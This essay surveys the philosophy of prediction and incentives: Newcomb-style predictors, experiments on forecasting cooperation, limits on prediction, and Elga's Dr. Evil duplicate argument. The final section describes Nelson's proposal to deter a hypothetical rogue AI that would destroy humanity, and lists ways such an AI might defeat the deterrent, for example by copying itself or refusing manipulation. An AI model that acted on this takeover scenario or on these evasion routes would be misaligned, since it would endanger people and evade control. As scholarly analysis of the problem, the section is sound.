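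Even if the disposition benefits the agent, should the agent act on it once the benefit is secure? Philosophers disagreed about the parallel question for nuclear threats, as Dworkin (1985) describes in *Nuclear Intentions*. Kavka and Lewis thought that being right to make a threat left open whether to carry it out. Gauthier held that carrying out a rational threat needs no further justification, and Dworkin thought the same of a legitimate threat.

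Gauthier changed his mind about threats in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He now held that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The hitchhiker should pay, because he is better off at home without the money than in the desert with it. Likewise, someone who has won the billionaire's million should drink the toxin. But a nation that retaliates after its threat has failed is worse off than if it had made no threat, so it should not retaliate. This test favours predictors who offer benefits but is little help to an agent that needs to deter an attack.

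### How well strangers predict each other

Gauthier's condition depends on how well people can read each other. In 1993, Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published an experiment on this, *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*. It involved 99 people in groups of three strangers. Each group talked for 30 minutes, knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow, and could make promises that nobody could enforce. Each person then chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two and predicted what each would do. The payoffs were $3, $2, $1 and $0, which are Gauthier's multiplied by three.

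Across 198 predictions, people expected their partners to cooperate 81.3% of the time, and the partners actually cooperated 73.7% of the time. Of the people expected to cooperate, 80.7% cooperated, and of those expected to defect, 56.8% defected.

| | Cooperated | Defected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner predicted cooperation | 130 | 31 | 161 |
| Partner predicted defection | 16 | 21 | 37 |

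The predictions were right 76% of the time, hardly better than the 74% achievable by predicting cooperation for everyone. They still carried information, because partners predicted cooperation for 89% of the people who cooperated and 60% of those who defected, so the sensitivity was about 0.29.

A sensitivity of 0.29 would not have made cooperation pay, even if everyone had cooperated with exactly those they expected to cooperate. A partner's cooperation was worth $2 more than their defection, and cooperating cost $1, so an EDT agent would have needed a sensitivity above 0.5. Gauthier's condition fails too. If the two members of a pair judge each other independently, p is about 0.89 × 0.89, or 0.79, and q is about 0.60. The ratio of p to q is about 1.3, but it must exceed 2 even in a population made up almost entirely of constrained maximisers. This calculation treats everyone who cooperated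 as a constrained maximiser, though some may have cooperated out of kindness. A sensitivity of 0.29 is still more than enough for cases like the hitchhiker's, where the reward is far more than 3.4 times the cost of complying.

The conversations may also have changed what people did. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) compared versions of the game with different rules for the conversation. Among players who had treated both partners alike, those who could make promises were about 33 percentage points less likely to defect than those who had talked for at most ten minutes and could not make promises. This estimate adjusts for sex, year of study and whether the player was studying economics. A predictor who talks to an agent first may therefore cause some of the compliance it predicts.

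Later experiments mostly found a weaker ability to predict. In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three new studies and combined them with the 1993 experiment and two others, in which people talked for 10 to 30 minutes in groups of up to four. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds of predicting cooperation when the partner cooperates divided by the odds of predicting it when the partner defects. A ratio of 1 means no predictive ability. The combined ratio was 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57), compared with about 5.5 from the counts in the table. Results differed between studies by more than chance would explain. One of the three new studies found no predictive ability (a ratio of 0.90), and another found a ratio of 4.00.

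An odds ratio of 2.19 implies a sensitivity of at most about 0.19, so the reward would have to be more than five times what the agent gives up by complying. The true sensitivity may be slightly higher, because Sparks and colleagues excluded people who had openly said they would defect and whose partners had always predicted this correctly.

People do worse when they don't know they will have to predict anything. Manson and colleagues had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes and then surprised them with a prisoner's dilemma. The students cooperated in 66% of their choices and predicted each other's no better than chance. Someone who means to reward or punish a choice is more like the players in the announced games, since they know what they want to find out and can ask about it. Parfit's driver, for example, can ask the man whether he will pay and watch his face as he answers.

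### Punishing someone before the offence

The philosopher Christopher New asked in 1992 whether it could be just to punish someone for an offence they have not yet committed. He imagined a motorist who is determined to speed tomorrow on a remote road, where the police will be unable to penalise him afterwards. A policeman knows beyond reasonable doubt that he will do it, and fines him today. The motorist pays, and then speeds. New called this prepunishment. He thought we resist it because we hardly ever know what people will do as surely as we can know what they have done. If we did, he saw no moral reason why the punishment should have to follow the offence.

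Human predictors are far from that standard. In the 1993 experiment, 16 of the 37 people whose partners expected them to defect went on to cooperate. If someone had fined all 37 in advance, 43% of the fines would have gone to people who did nothing wrong.

Saul Smilansky objected in 1994 that better knowledge would not be enough to justify the fine, because the motorist is innocent when he pays it. However determined he is to offend, he could change his mind, and Smilansky thought that respecting him as a person requires leaving him the chance to do so.

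It is also doubtful that the fine is a punishment. Punishment usually means harm imposed on an offender for an offence, and fining New's motorist fits that definition only if the offence can lie in the future. If the fine shocked him into driving slowly, there would be no offence, and the policeman would have harmed an innocent man.

The fine also gives the motorist no reason to slow down, because he has already paid it and will not get it back. As with Death's appointment book, the forecast could influence an EDT agent only if the policeman did not fine drivers he expected to obey the limit.

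In 2007, Smilansky used the problem to argue against compatibilists, who hold that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. If the causes of the motorist's offence are already in place and the policeman knows them, the offence is as settled as one in the past. Smilansky argued that compatibilists then have no principled reason to make the policeman wait, and he took this to show how far their view departs from ordinary morality. Compatibilists can reply that the motorist can still refrain, because he would refrain if he chose to, and the forecast shows only that he won't choose to. But they would still have to explain why the policeman should wait for a choice whose outcome he already knows.

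## The objection that prediction requires a full simulation, 1965 to 2013

New's policeman knows beyond reasonable doubt what the motorist will do, but New didn't explain how. A common objection to predictors like this is that nobody could reliably forecast a person's choice without a full simulation, meaning a running copy of the person detailed enough to go through the same decision process. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a view of this kind in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He points out that a person could decide how many boxes to take on any basis at all, such as whether an obscure childhood friend's name has an even or odd number of letters. He thinks a predictor who can reliably foresee the decision must therefore have a simulation so detailed that it amounts to a second copy of the person. He calls the prediction problem "you-complete", by analogy with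 problems in computer science whose solution would also solve every other problem in their class.

This explains what a predictor would need to be right about someone no matter how they made their choice. A predictor may need less to be right about people who choose for ordinary reasons, or to be right somewhat more often than chance. Other writers have looked for firmer limits on prediction in logic, the theory of computation and physics. Some of these limits, if they held, would defeat even a predictor with a full simulation.

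### Defying the forecast

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argues that some choices are unpredictable in principle. He considers a chooser who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about the difference between the best and worst options. He calls this person "contrapredictive" and thinks the motive is common in cards, business, love and war. If the predictor announces a forecast, this person does something else. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help if the chooser knows everything the predictor knows and has time to work out the forecast.

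Suppose the options are A and B, and the predictor's information implies a forecast.

- The chooser has the same information and so derives the same forecast.
- If the forecast is A, the chooser picks B. If it is B, the chooser picks A.
- The forecast is therefore false in either case.
- True information can't imply a false forecast, so it implies no forecast at all.

This is a diagonal argument, a proof that defines something to differ from every item on a list. Here the list is the possible forecasts, and the chooser's behaviour differs from each of them. Scriven thought it would be simple to program a computer to behave this way, so the result doesn't depend on anything special about humans. He also didn't think the argument refuted determinism, because someone could still explain afterwards exactly why the chooser picked B.

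Scriven described an experiment to show that he could defy any forecast he heard. A predictor guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven does the opposite. One success proves little, since an all-knowing predictor might have announced the other direction. But each guess has an even chance of matching what that predictor would have announced, so the chance that none of ten guesses matched is below one in a thousand.

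David Lewis, the philosopher who later defended two-boxing, and Jane Shelby Richardson replied to Scriven in 1966 in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They first dismiss the easy answer that the predictor should foresee the defiance and reverse its forecast. However often the predictor reverses itself, the chooser reproduces the final forecast and defies it. Their own objection is that Scriven assumed, without noticing, that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations.

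To forecast the choice, the predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, including the chooser's attempt to derive the forecast. To derive it, the chooser has to work through the predictor's calculation. The more one calculates, the more the other has to. Suppose each needs 10% more steps than the other performs. If the chooser performs 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,100, and the chooser would then need 1,210 to derive the forecast. They can't both have enough steps. Either the predictor does, and the chooser runs out of time before finding the forecast, which then comes true, or the chooser does, and the predictor has to guess.

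Lewis and Richardson call Scriven's assumption the Compatibility Premise, and they find no reason to accept it. Without it, his argument shows only that for every predictor there is some possible chooser it can't predict. He wanted the stronger conclusion that there is some possible chooser whom no predictor can predict. Scriven could try to reach it by supposing that the chooser can calculate for as long as necessary. But a predictor could then have the same ability, and unless the Compatibility Premise is true, neither would ever finish. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

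Scriven's argument also hardly applies to most predictors who offer rewards, because they can keep their information to themselves. Newcomb's being might have measured the chooser's brain, but the chooser doesn't have the measurements. Scriven accepts that a predictor can succeed as long as the chooser doesn't know what data or skill it is using. The predictor can prove its success later, as Aaronson suggests, by putting the forecast in a sealed envelope, or by publishing it in encrypted form and releasing the key after the choice.

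Even if the forecast leaks, most agents do not want to prove it wrong. The table shows how four kinds of agent might respond to an announced forecast.

| Agent | Told "you will comply" | Told "you will refuse" | Announced forecast that comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defiant | Refuses | Complies | None |
| Refuses regardless | Refuses | Refuses | Refusal |
| Complies regardless | Complies | Complies | Compliance |
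| Does as told | Complies | Refuses | Either |

Only the defiant agent fits Scriven's description. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem does not, because they would take both boxes whichever choice they learned the being had predicted. They would falsify a prediction of one box, but the being can safely predict two. A defiant person told that the being expected two boxes would leave the $1,000 and take only the empty box.

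*Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, an internet forum post, presents a modern version of Scriven's case in which a superintelligence shows you a formal proof of what you will do. You can ignore the proof and do something else, in which case it wasn't correct. A commenter replies that the superintelligence could search for a proof that you would go along with after seeing it. If the proof affects people only as an announcement would, the search succeeds for every agent in the table except the defiant one.

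### Lloyd's theorem

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) asks how hard it is to predict decision-makers in general, whether or not they want to avoid prediction. He treats each one as a computer program, called a decider, that receives a description of a problem and either answers yes or no or runs forever without answering. Alan Turing had proved in the 1930s that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. A program that could forecast every decider would solve the halting problem, because it could identify the deciders that never reach a decision, so no such program can exist.

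Real decisions have deadlines, however, so Lloyd gives each decider a limit of T steps, where T can grow with the length of the inputs, and counts a failure to answer in time as a no. A forecaster can then predict any decider's answer by running it until the deadline, but Lloyd shows that no general forecasting method can always finish within T steps. He adapts Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns's 1965 proof of what is now called the time hierarchy theorem.

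Number the deciders and the problems, and picture a table in which the entry f(d, k) is decider d's answer to problem k. Suppose that some program could work out any entry within the time limit. Someone could then build a new decider, g, which looks up the entry f(k, k) when given problem k and answers the opposite:

g(k) = NOT f(k, k).

Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so the new decider g also meets the deadline and has its own row in the table. When g is given the problem that has its own number, the table lists its answer as f(g, g), but g was built to answer NOT f(g, g). This is a contradiction, so the fast forecasting program can't exist. Like Scriven's contrapredictive chooser, g calculates what the forecast about it would be and does the opposite.

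The theorem guarantees only that a method that has to be right about every decider and every problem will sometimes take longer than the decider does. This need not happen often, or with any decider that a particular predictor cares about. A program that counts to a billion and then answers yes takes a long time to run, but anyone who reads it can forecast the answer at once. Lloyd accepts that some deciders are always predictable and that all of them are predictable some of the time. He adds that if forecasting methods are allowed to make mistakes, their failure rates can be made lower and lower, but never zero. He also says that there is no general way to tell in advance which decisions are predictable.

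Lloyd writes that for years he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe for lunch. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order, presumably without simulating his deliberations. Lloyd sometimes writes as though anyone who wants to predict a decision must put in at least as much effort as the person making it, but his theorem doesn't show this, and his wife seems to be a counterexample.

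For deciders without such habits, a predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the decider has, because, as Aaronson notes, a single program can reproduce any computation of n² steps in about n^2.0001 steps. The theorem also concerns steps rather than seconds, so a faster machine could finish first even if it had to take more steps. Lloyd himself imagines a computer that simulates a brain faster than the brain works. He also points out that simulating someone's decision process may take much less computation than simulating the whole person.

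### Whether a forecast has to contain a copy

A predictor with enough computing power might still have to reproduce the agent's thinking to get the right answer. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many systems are "computationally irreducible", meaning the only way to find out what they will do is to simulate them in detail. Kepler's laws, by contrast, give a good approximation to the orbit of a gas planet without tracking its molecules. Wolfram suspected human behaviour has no such shortcut, and that this is why people seem to have free will.

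Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, make the stronger conjecture that for most processes, a successful prediction requires an almost exact, step-by-step simulation of everything in the process that affects the result, however long the computer takes. In their example, a cook who knows thousands of breakfasts sometimes remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Scientists scan his apartment and his brain overnight, and a computer locked in a safe works out what he will cook. If the conjecture is right, the computation would typically have to include something that corresponds to his memory of his wife.

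The paper doesn't prove the conjecture, and much of it is about how to state the conjecture precisely. Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns a universal computer, which can reproduce exactly what any program would output. Someone who wants to reward John for making the omelette has an easier task, because they only need to predict whether he will make it, and they can be wrong some of the time. If he tended to make it on his wife's birthday, a neighbour who knew the date could predict better than chance without representing any of his thoughts.

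### Reading a brain without destroying it

Aaronson treats it as an open question whether a predictor could gather enough information about a person, and he doesn't rest his case on computation. He looks for a limit in the laws of physics rather than arguing that scanning a brain would be very hard, because someone can always imagine future technology that could do it, such as tiny robots that record every connection between neurons.

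He finds a candidate in quantum mechanics. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, has a state of the form α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the numbers α and β determine the probabilities of measuring 0 or 1. A measurement gives only one of these two results and destroys the rest of the information. According to the no-cloning theorem, no device can copy an unknown state of this kind either. Two copies would have the joint state

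(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩,

which contains squares and products of α and β. But physical processes in quantum mechanics are linear, so they can't turn α and β into α² and αβ. If a person's choices depended on quantum states in the brain, a predictor might therefore be unable to read those states without changing them.

Aaronson is interested in a deeper kind of unpredictability that economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has a reliable way to assign probabilities. Ordinary quantum randomness wouldn't provide it, because a predictor that knows a quantum state can calculate the probability of every result, and the person is then as predictable as a radioactive atom. Aaronson suggests that some quantum states, which he calls "freebits", may have survived from the early universe without leaving any trace that a predictor could measure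 harmlessly. A freebit might arrive in the brain as a photon, which an electron absorbs. This shifts a few molecules near a channel in a neuron, the channel opens, the neuron fires and sets off others, and the person makes a different decision.

For this to work, the effect would have to grow from one photon to a decision in a time on the order of seconds, because after a year the connection would be too remote to matter. It would also have to reach the decision without affecting other things that a predictor could measure instead. And the photon's state couldn't have come from an ordinary source such as a laser, since the predictor could have examined the laser. Radiation left over from the Big Bang is one possible carrier, but Aaronson doubts that it could be the only one, since people would then lose this kind of freedom in a deep mine, for instance. The neuroscientists he cites don't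 know whether the apparent randomness of neurons comes from quantum events.

Aaronson claims only that his freebit picture is coherent and testable. He says he remains sceptical of it, and he doesn't think the brain is a quantum computer. He takes one objection particularly seriously. It describes an AI program that makes intelligent decisions but, when two options seem about equally good, uses the movements of a gerbil in a box to choose between them. Even if nobody can predict the gerbil, it contributes nothing to the AI's intelligence, and someone could replace it with a random-number generator without changing the program. Unreadable quantum events in the brain might be like the gerbil. The smallest details that matter for thinking may be far larger than the scale at which the no-cloning theorem becomes relevant, in which case a scanner could record them all without damage. Aaronson replies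 that the noise in a brain may not be so easy to separate from the thinking, but he regards this as an empirical question for neuroscience.

The gerbil matters less to a predictor who only wants to influence behaviour than it does to Aaronson, because someone with a copy of the AI's program could still forecast every decision except the ties. The physical objection also does not apply to an agent that is an ordinary computer program, because anyone with access to its code can copy it exactly.

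Aaronson accepts that people are partly predictable, or advertisers would have nothing to exploit. He wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys a user would press next, and it was regularly right about 70% of the time. But he thinks beating chance is not enough to matter for free will, and that predictability alone would refute his account of it only if people became as predictable as comets. An incentive can work with less accurate predictions than that.

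### How much accuracy the incentive needs

An EDT agent has reason to comply when sensitivity multiplied by the reward exceeds the cost of complying. Unreadable choices lower sensitivity, but they reduce it to zero only if every choice is unreadable. Suppose a predictor correctly predicts 95% of the choices it can read and guesses the rest by tossing a coin. Suppose also that its error rate and the share of unreadable choices are the same for those who comply and those who refuse. In the table, c is again the cost of complying.

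| Share of choices it can't read | Overall accuracy | Sensitivity | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.90 | more than about 1.1c |
| 20% | 86% | 0.72 | more than about 1.4c |
| 50% | 72.5% | 0.45 | more than about 2.2c |
| 90% | 54.5% | 0.09 | more than about 11c |
| 99% | 50.45% | 0.009 | more than about 111c |

In Newcomb's problem the reward is 1,000 times the cost, so this predictor could fail to read about 99.8% of choices and still give an EDT agent a reason to take one box.

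These averages apply only to an agent who can't tell whether its own choice is one of the unreadable ones. Someone who has wavered for hours between two options has some evidence that their choice is finely balanced, and for them the sensitivity may be close to zero. Aaronson imagines a machine that correctly predicts what people will eat, watch and wear, but is regularly wrong about the decisions that change their lives. He mentions the philosopher Robert Kane's suggestion that people are really free only in a few choices that help to form who they are. A predictor might have little influence over choices like these, even with an excellent record on everything else. Offering more money might help by leaving fewer people undecided, but only among those who already gave the forecast some credence.

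Agents can also deliberately make themselves unpredictable. Scriven notes that someone who chooses among n options with a good randomiser leaves the predictor a 1/n chance of being right, and if the randomiser is a quantum device, even a full simulation of the person won't improve those odds. The reward is then equally likely whichever option comes up, so sensitivity is zero. But this rarely benefits the agent, because the predictor may be able to foresee the decision to randomise. Newcomb's being, for example, leaves the closed box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random. A predictor that makes threats could likewise punish everyone it expects to toss a coin.

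More computing power can't make up for missing information about the agent. If two people left identical records but would choose differently, a predictor who has only the records must make the same forecast about both. Suppose a predictor knows only whether each of 1,000 people grew up in a town or in the country. Of the 500 from towns, 400 will comply, and of the 500 from the country, 200 will. If the predictor rewards only the people from towns, it is right about 70% of the 1,000. It rewards two-thirds of those who comply and a quarter of those who refuse, and the difference between those rates is a sensitivity of about 0.42.

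Yet if the people know how the predictor decides, none of them has a reason to comply. Those from towns know they will get the reward and those from the country know they won't, whatever they choose. Once a person knows what is on their record, their choice tells them nothing more about the forecast, so the sensitivity that matters to them is zero. Nozick had noticed something similar in his case of the scholar and the baseball player, where a man who knows his own preferences learns little about his genes from acting on them.

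A forecast can therefore influence an EDT agent only if it depends on something that varies with the agent's choice and that the agent doesn't already know. A full simulation would usually qualify. Lloyd's argument implies that deciders can't in general know what they will decide before they deliberate, so the agent wouldn't already know the simulation's result. But a predictor can meet the condition with much less. The driver in Parfit's desert would meet it if he could read signs of honesty in a stranger's face that the stranger didn't know were there.

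## Predictors that copy the chooser, 2004 to 2007

If Aaronson is right that nobody can reliably predict a person without running a full simulation of them, reliable predictors would be rare, but they might have more influence over the people they did predict. A simulation that deliberates the same way as the person might also have the same experiences, including wondering what to do. If so, a person facing the boxes couldn't tell whether they were the original or the copy. If they were the copy, their choice would cause the prediction, so even a CDT agent could have a reason to comply.

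In philosophy, a self-locating belief is a belief about which of several indistinguishable individuals one is. In the best-known case where such a belief gives someone a reason to comply, someone threatens a villain.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga describes Dr. Evil, who is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and plans to destroy the Earth with a bomb. The Philosophy Defense Force (PDF), which he knows never misleads anyone, sends him a message telling him that it has just created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup acts within ten minutes as though he were deactivating the battlestation and surrendering, the PDF will treat Dup well. Otherwise it will torture him.

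The PDF can't reach Dr. Evil. It only has to punish Dup for what Dup does, without forecasting what Dr. Evil will do. Elga argues that once Dr. Evil has read the message, he can no longer be sure who he is, though he might have planned to ignore such a message because he knew who he was and didn't care what happened to duplicates.

He compares Dr. Evil to O'Leary, a man locked in the boot of his car overnight. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at one, he remembers no earlier waking, but he would remember none at two either, so he should be unsure what time it is. Similarly, Dr. Evil's memories of growing up as an evil mastermind don't tell him whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup, because Dup has the same memories.

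Elga argues that Dr. Evil should give a probability of one half to being Dup. He relies on a principle of indifference, under which similar predicaments deserve equal credence. Two predicaments are similar if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly the same to the people in them. Without the restriction to one world, people would have to think it just as likely that they were brains in vats in some other possible world, which Elga calls absurd. He contrasts this with the philosopher Hartry Field's story about a maintenance man who is dusting brains in vats and has good reason to worry that he is one of them, because he notices that they are all running a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats".

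To defend the figure of one half, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, which has no bearing on the duplication. Write H and T for heads and tails, A for "I am Al" and D for "I am the duplicate". Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes:

- P(H) = 0.1
- P(H | HA or TA) = 0.1
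- P(H | HA or TD) = 0.1

By the definition of conditional probability, the last two claims make P(HA)/P(HA or TA) equal to P(HA)/P(HA or TD). So P(TA) = P(TD), which means that if the coin landed tails, Al is as likely to be the duplicate as the original. Adding the claim that P(H) is 0.1 gives the same result for heads.

The last claim is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a variant in which the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails. Whoever wakes knows that "HA or TD" is true. Elga argues that this person has learned nothing relevant to the coin toss and should still give heads a probability of 10%. If they instead trusted their memories of being Al, they would conclude that the coin had landed heads, although Al could have known the night before that whoever woke would think so.

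Elga concludes that Dr. Evil ought to surrender. Let c be what surrendering costs Dr. Evil if he is the original, and R the harm of torture. With n duplicates, his credence in being one of them is n/(n + 1). If he cares only about what happens to himself, surrender is better when n/(n + 1) × R > 1/(n + 1) × c, which simplifies to

n × R > c.

If losing his plan would be 50 times as bad for him as the torture, one duplicate is not enough to make him surrender, but 51 are. A CDT agent can accept this calculation because, if he is a duplicate, refusing causes him to suffer. A fanatic who cared only about destroying the Earth would not surrender however many duplicates there were.

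Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with his conclusion, because Dr. Evil could protect himself by making his own copies. Suppose he has already filled the battlestation with m brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and set up to suffer the same torture if it surrenders. He should then surrender only if (n − m) × R > c. The PDF could respond with thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga disliked the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race".

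### Doubts about indifference

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson argues that Elga confuses ignorance with even odds. A roulette player has a good reason to give each slot the same probability. Whether an American city will suffer a nuclear attack this century is a case of Knightian uncertainty, because nobody has a comparable reason to give it a precise probability. Weatherson thinks Al's identity is uncertain in the same way, so Al should hold a range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8, for being himself and the same range for being the duplicate.

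Weatherson illustrates this with a horse race. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this, so she assigns a probability of one sixth to the die having landed on two. She knows nothing about the horses. Then she hears a party next door and learns that Mack has won. She now knows that he rolled a two only if horse two won the race, and she has no precise probability for that. Her probability that he rolled a two becomes imprecise, although she has no reason to raise or lower it. Likewise, in the variant where only one person wakes, Al learns on waking that the coin landed heads only if he is Al.

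If Dr. Evil's credence in being Dup is d, surrender is better when d × R > (1 − d) × c, where R is how bad the torture would be and c is how bad surrendering would be. At d = 0.2, the torture has to be more than four times as bad as surrendering, and at d = 0.8, more than a quarter as bad. If his credence is a range from 0.2 to 0.8, his beliefs don't settle what he should do about threats between those limits. The PDF could still get him to surrender with a harsh enough threat, unless his range went down to zero.

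Weatherson also argues that indifference leads to paradox. Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a fair die and torture him if it lands on six. Otherwise he will release Odysseus, make two duplicates of him as he was, and tell them both the same story. He will then roll again to decide whether to torture both duplicates or make two more of each, and so on until he tortures someone. The die gives Odysseus a one in six chance of torture. But if there is only one Odysseus, he is tortured; if there are three, two of them are; if there are seven, four are. By indifference, his chance is above one half however many there turn out to be. Someone who accepts the principle must therefore reject the plausible rule that a claim that is more than 50% likely on every possibility is more than 50% likely overall. Weatherson admits that the argument isn't conclusive. It also depends on the possibility,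 even if its probability is zero, that the duplication never ends. That possibility doesn't arise for a Dr. Evil who knows there is exactly one duplicate.

A narrower criticism comes from Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*. They think that equal credences are reasonable when there is no reason for unequal ones, but that Elga's proof of this is circular. Suppose Al would be 90% confident of being Al if he woke after an ordinary duplication. In the variant where only one person wakes, his credence in heads should then be

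(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5,

and not 0.1. It stays at 0.1 only if he already thinks he is equally likely to be either person, which is what Elga set out to prove. Elga told them by email that he could treat the disputed claim as a premise, provided it was plausible in its own right. They don't find it so.

These critics' arguments weaken the threat but don't remove it. Even if Dr. Evil stays 99% sure that he is the original, he should still surrender if the torture would be more than 99 times as bad as losing his plan.

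### Newcomb's chooser as a possible copy

A person facing Newcomb's boxes can reason in a similar way. Aaronson suggested this in a blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), as did the statistician Radford Neal in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). In 2013 Aaronson wrote that this reasoning was the only justification for taking one box that made sense to him.

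Suppose the predictor runs one simulation of the chooser, and fills the closed box if the simulated person takes only that box. The chooser gives a probability of one half to being the simulation and cares only about how much money the original ends up with. If the chooser is the simulation, leaving the $1,000 puts $1,000,000 in the original's box. If the chooser is the original, it just loses $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore

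½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

A CDT agent can accept this too, if its credence that it is the copy is above 1/1001, or about 0.1%. Someone who saw a 1% chance that the predictor worked by simulation, and split that 1% evenly between being the original and being the copy, would have a credence of 0.5%, well above the threshold.

A two-boxer can object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because Lewis required that nothing the agent does now affects whether the million arrives. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), Neal acknowledges this worry but argues that a nearly perfect predictor of people would have to simulate their thoughts. CDT then recommends taking one box. A predictor that was only accurate enough to persuade EDT agents could use present-day technology to find statistical patterns, and Neal thinks people facing such a predictor should take both boxes.

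The $499,500 depends on the copy caring about the original. When Aaronson posted the idea in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, one reader asked what the simulated person would find in the box, and another asked why the predictor wouldn't end the simulation once it had its answer. Aaronson called the first question "extremely interesting". If the predictor ends the simulation at the moment of choice, the copy gains nothing either way. A chooser who cares only about themselves, whether they are the original or the copy, should then take both boxes, because only the original can receive money and gets $1,000 more by taking both. But a chooser with even odds of being the copy should take one box if they care more than a thousandth as much about the original's money as about their own. To influence completely selfish people, a predictor has to reward or harm the copy itself, as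 in the PDF.

The argument also assumes that the copy has experiences. In *Outside the Box*, an article from the physics research foundation FQXi, a researcher named Hayden says it is widely believed that a good enough simulation of a brain would have experiences like the original's. If this is false, people who notice that they have experiences can conclude that they are the original. But a simulation without experiences would still reason the same way, reach the same conclusion and take both boxes, so the original would find the closed box empty.

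According to *Newcomb's Paradox*, a page on a personal website, Aaronson's 2005 version defined "you" as anything that can accurately predict your behaviour, so the predictor's simulation counted as you. But a definition can't make anyone unsure who they are. For example, Lloyd's wife could predict his lunch order, but this gave him no reason to wonder whether he was her.

Finally, the chooser must have no clue whether they are the original or the copy. A predictor who scanned someone yesterday may not have known that it would rain today or that the person would have a headache. The simulation may lack these details, but that helps the chooser only if they know what is missing. Elga's principle covers only predicaments that feel exactly alike, and Weatherson shows that near matches cause problems. He imagines a student and 999 duplicates in cells whose colours change so gradually, from green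 through blue, red and yellow and back to green, that nobody could tell any cell from the next. If neighbouring cells deserve equal credence, the student in the green cell should think she is just as likely to be in the red one, which she can see is false. To avoid this, Weatherson suggests counting two predicaments as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same others.

Neal finds that if the predictor runs several imperfect simulations of the chooser, the chooser may do best by deciding at random. The benefit can be tiny, as in a case with three perfect simulations that each randomise separately and a predictor that follows the majority. There, someone who takes both boxes one time in 6,000 gains an average of about 17 cents from the extra $1,000 and loses about 8 cents from occasionally missing the million.

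### Nelson's promise to a hostile AI

A computer program is much easier to copy than a person. In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed on a mailing list that people could use this fact to deter a hostile AI before anyone had built it. He imagined two possible futures. In one, people create a powerful friendly AI in 2040. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out a calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone.

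Nelson proposed making a public promise in advance. If the friendly AI arrives, its creators will ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI, with the beliefs, goals and observations it would have had. They will run the copy until it thinks it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity. If it goes ahead, they will switch it off before it finishes calculating C. If it holds back and looks for a harmless way to calculate C, they will let it finish. A rogue AI that had read the internet would know about the promise and couldn't be sure that it wasn't the copy.

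Nelson later came across Elga's paper and called it a similar approach. In his blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he guessed that Elga would not really surrender in Dr. Evil's place, and admitted that nobody could test the guess. But Dr. Evil and Dup live in the same world, whereas the rogue AI exists in one possible future and its copy in another. Elga's principle therefore doesn't apply, and the AI has to consider how likely each future was. Suppose it thinks that they were equally likely, that the friendly AI's creators would keep the promise one time in ten, and that they would copy this particular AI one time in a thousand. Its credence that it is the copy is then only about 0.01%.

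Running more copies might not help. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should take their own existence as evidence that there are many observers rather than few, so a thousand copies would make the friendly future more credible to the AI. Without that assumption, a thousand copies may be no more convincing than one.

Nelson listed six ways his plan could fail:

- The AI might destroy the world before it considers that it may be in a simulation.
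- Its way of reasoning might wrongly reject the possibility.
- Its creators might program it to assume that its world is real.
- It might have evolved to act on that assumption.
- It might make many simulated copies of itself, as Dr. Evil could with his vats.
- Its goals might concern only things outside any simulation, or include refusing to let anyone manipulate it.

He thought the plan had a small but not negligible chance of success and might be worth trying given the stakes. In an earlier post he had proposed an "Open Promise", under which people would later ask an AI to find the best promise they could have made, and then keep it. The promise could use no more than about 0.00001 of their future resources. In return, it might lower the chance of humanity's destruction from 50% to just under 49.9995%.

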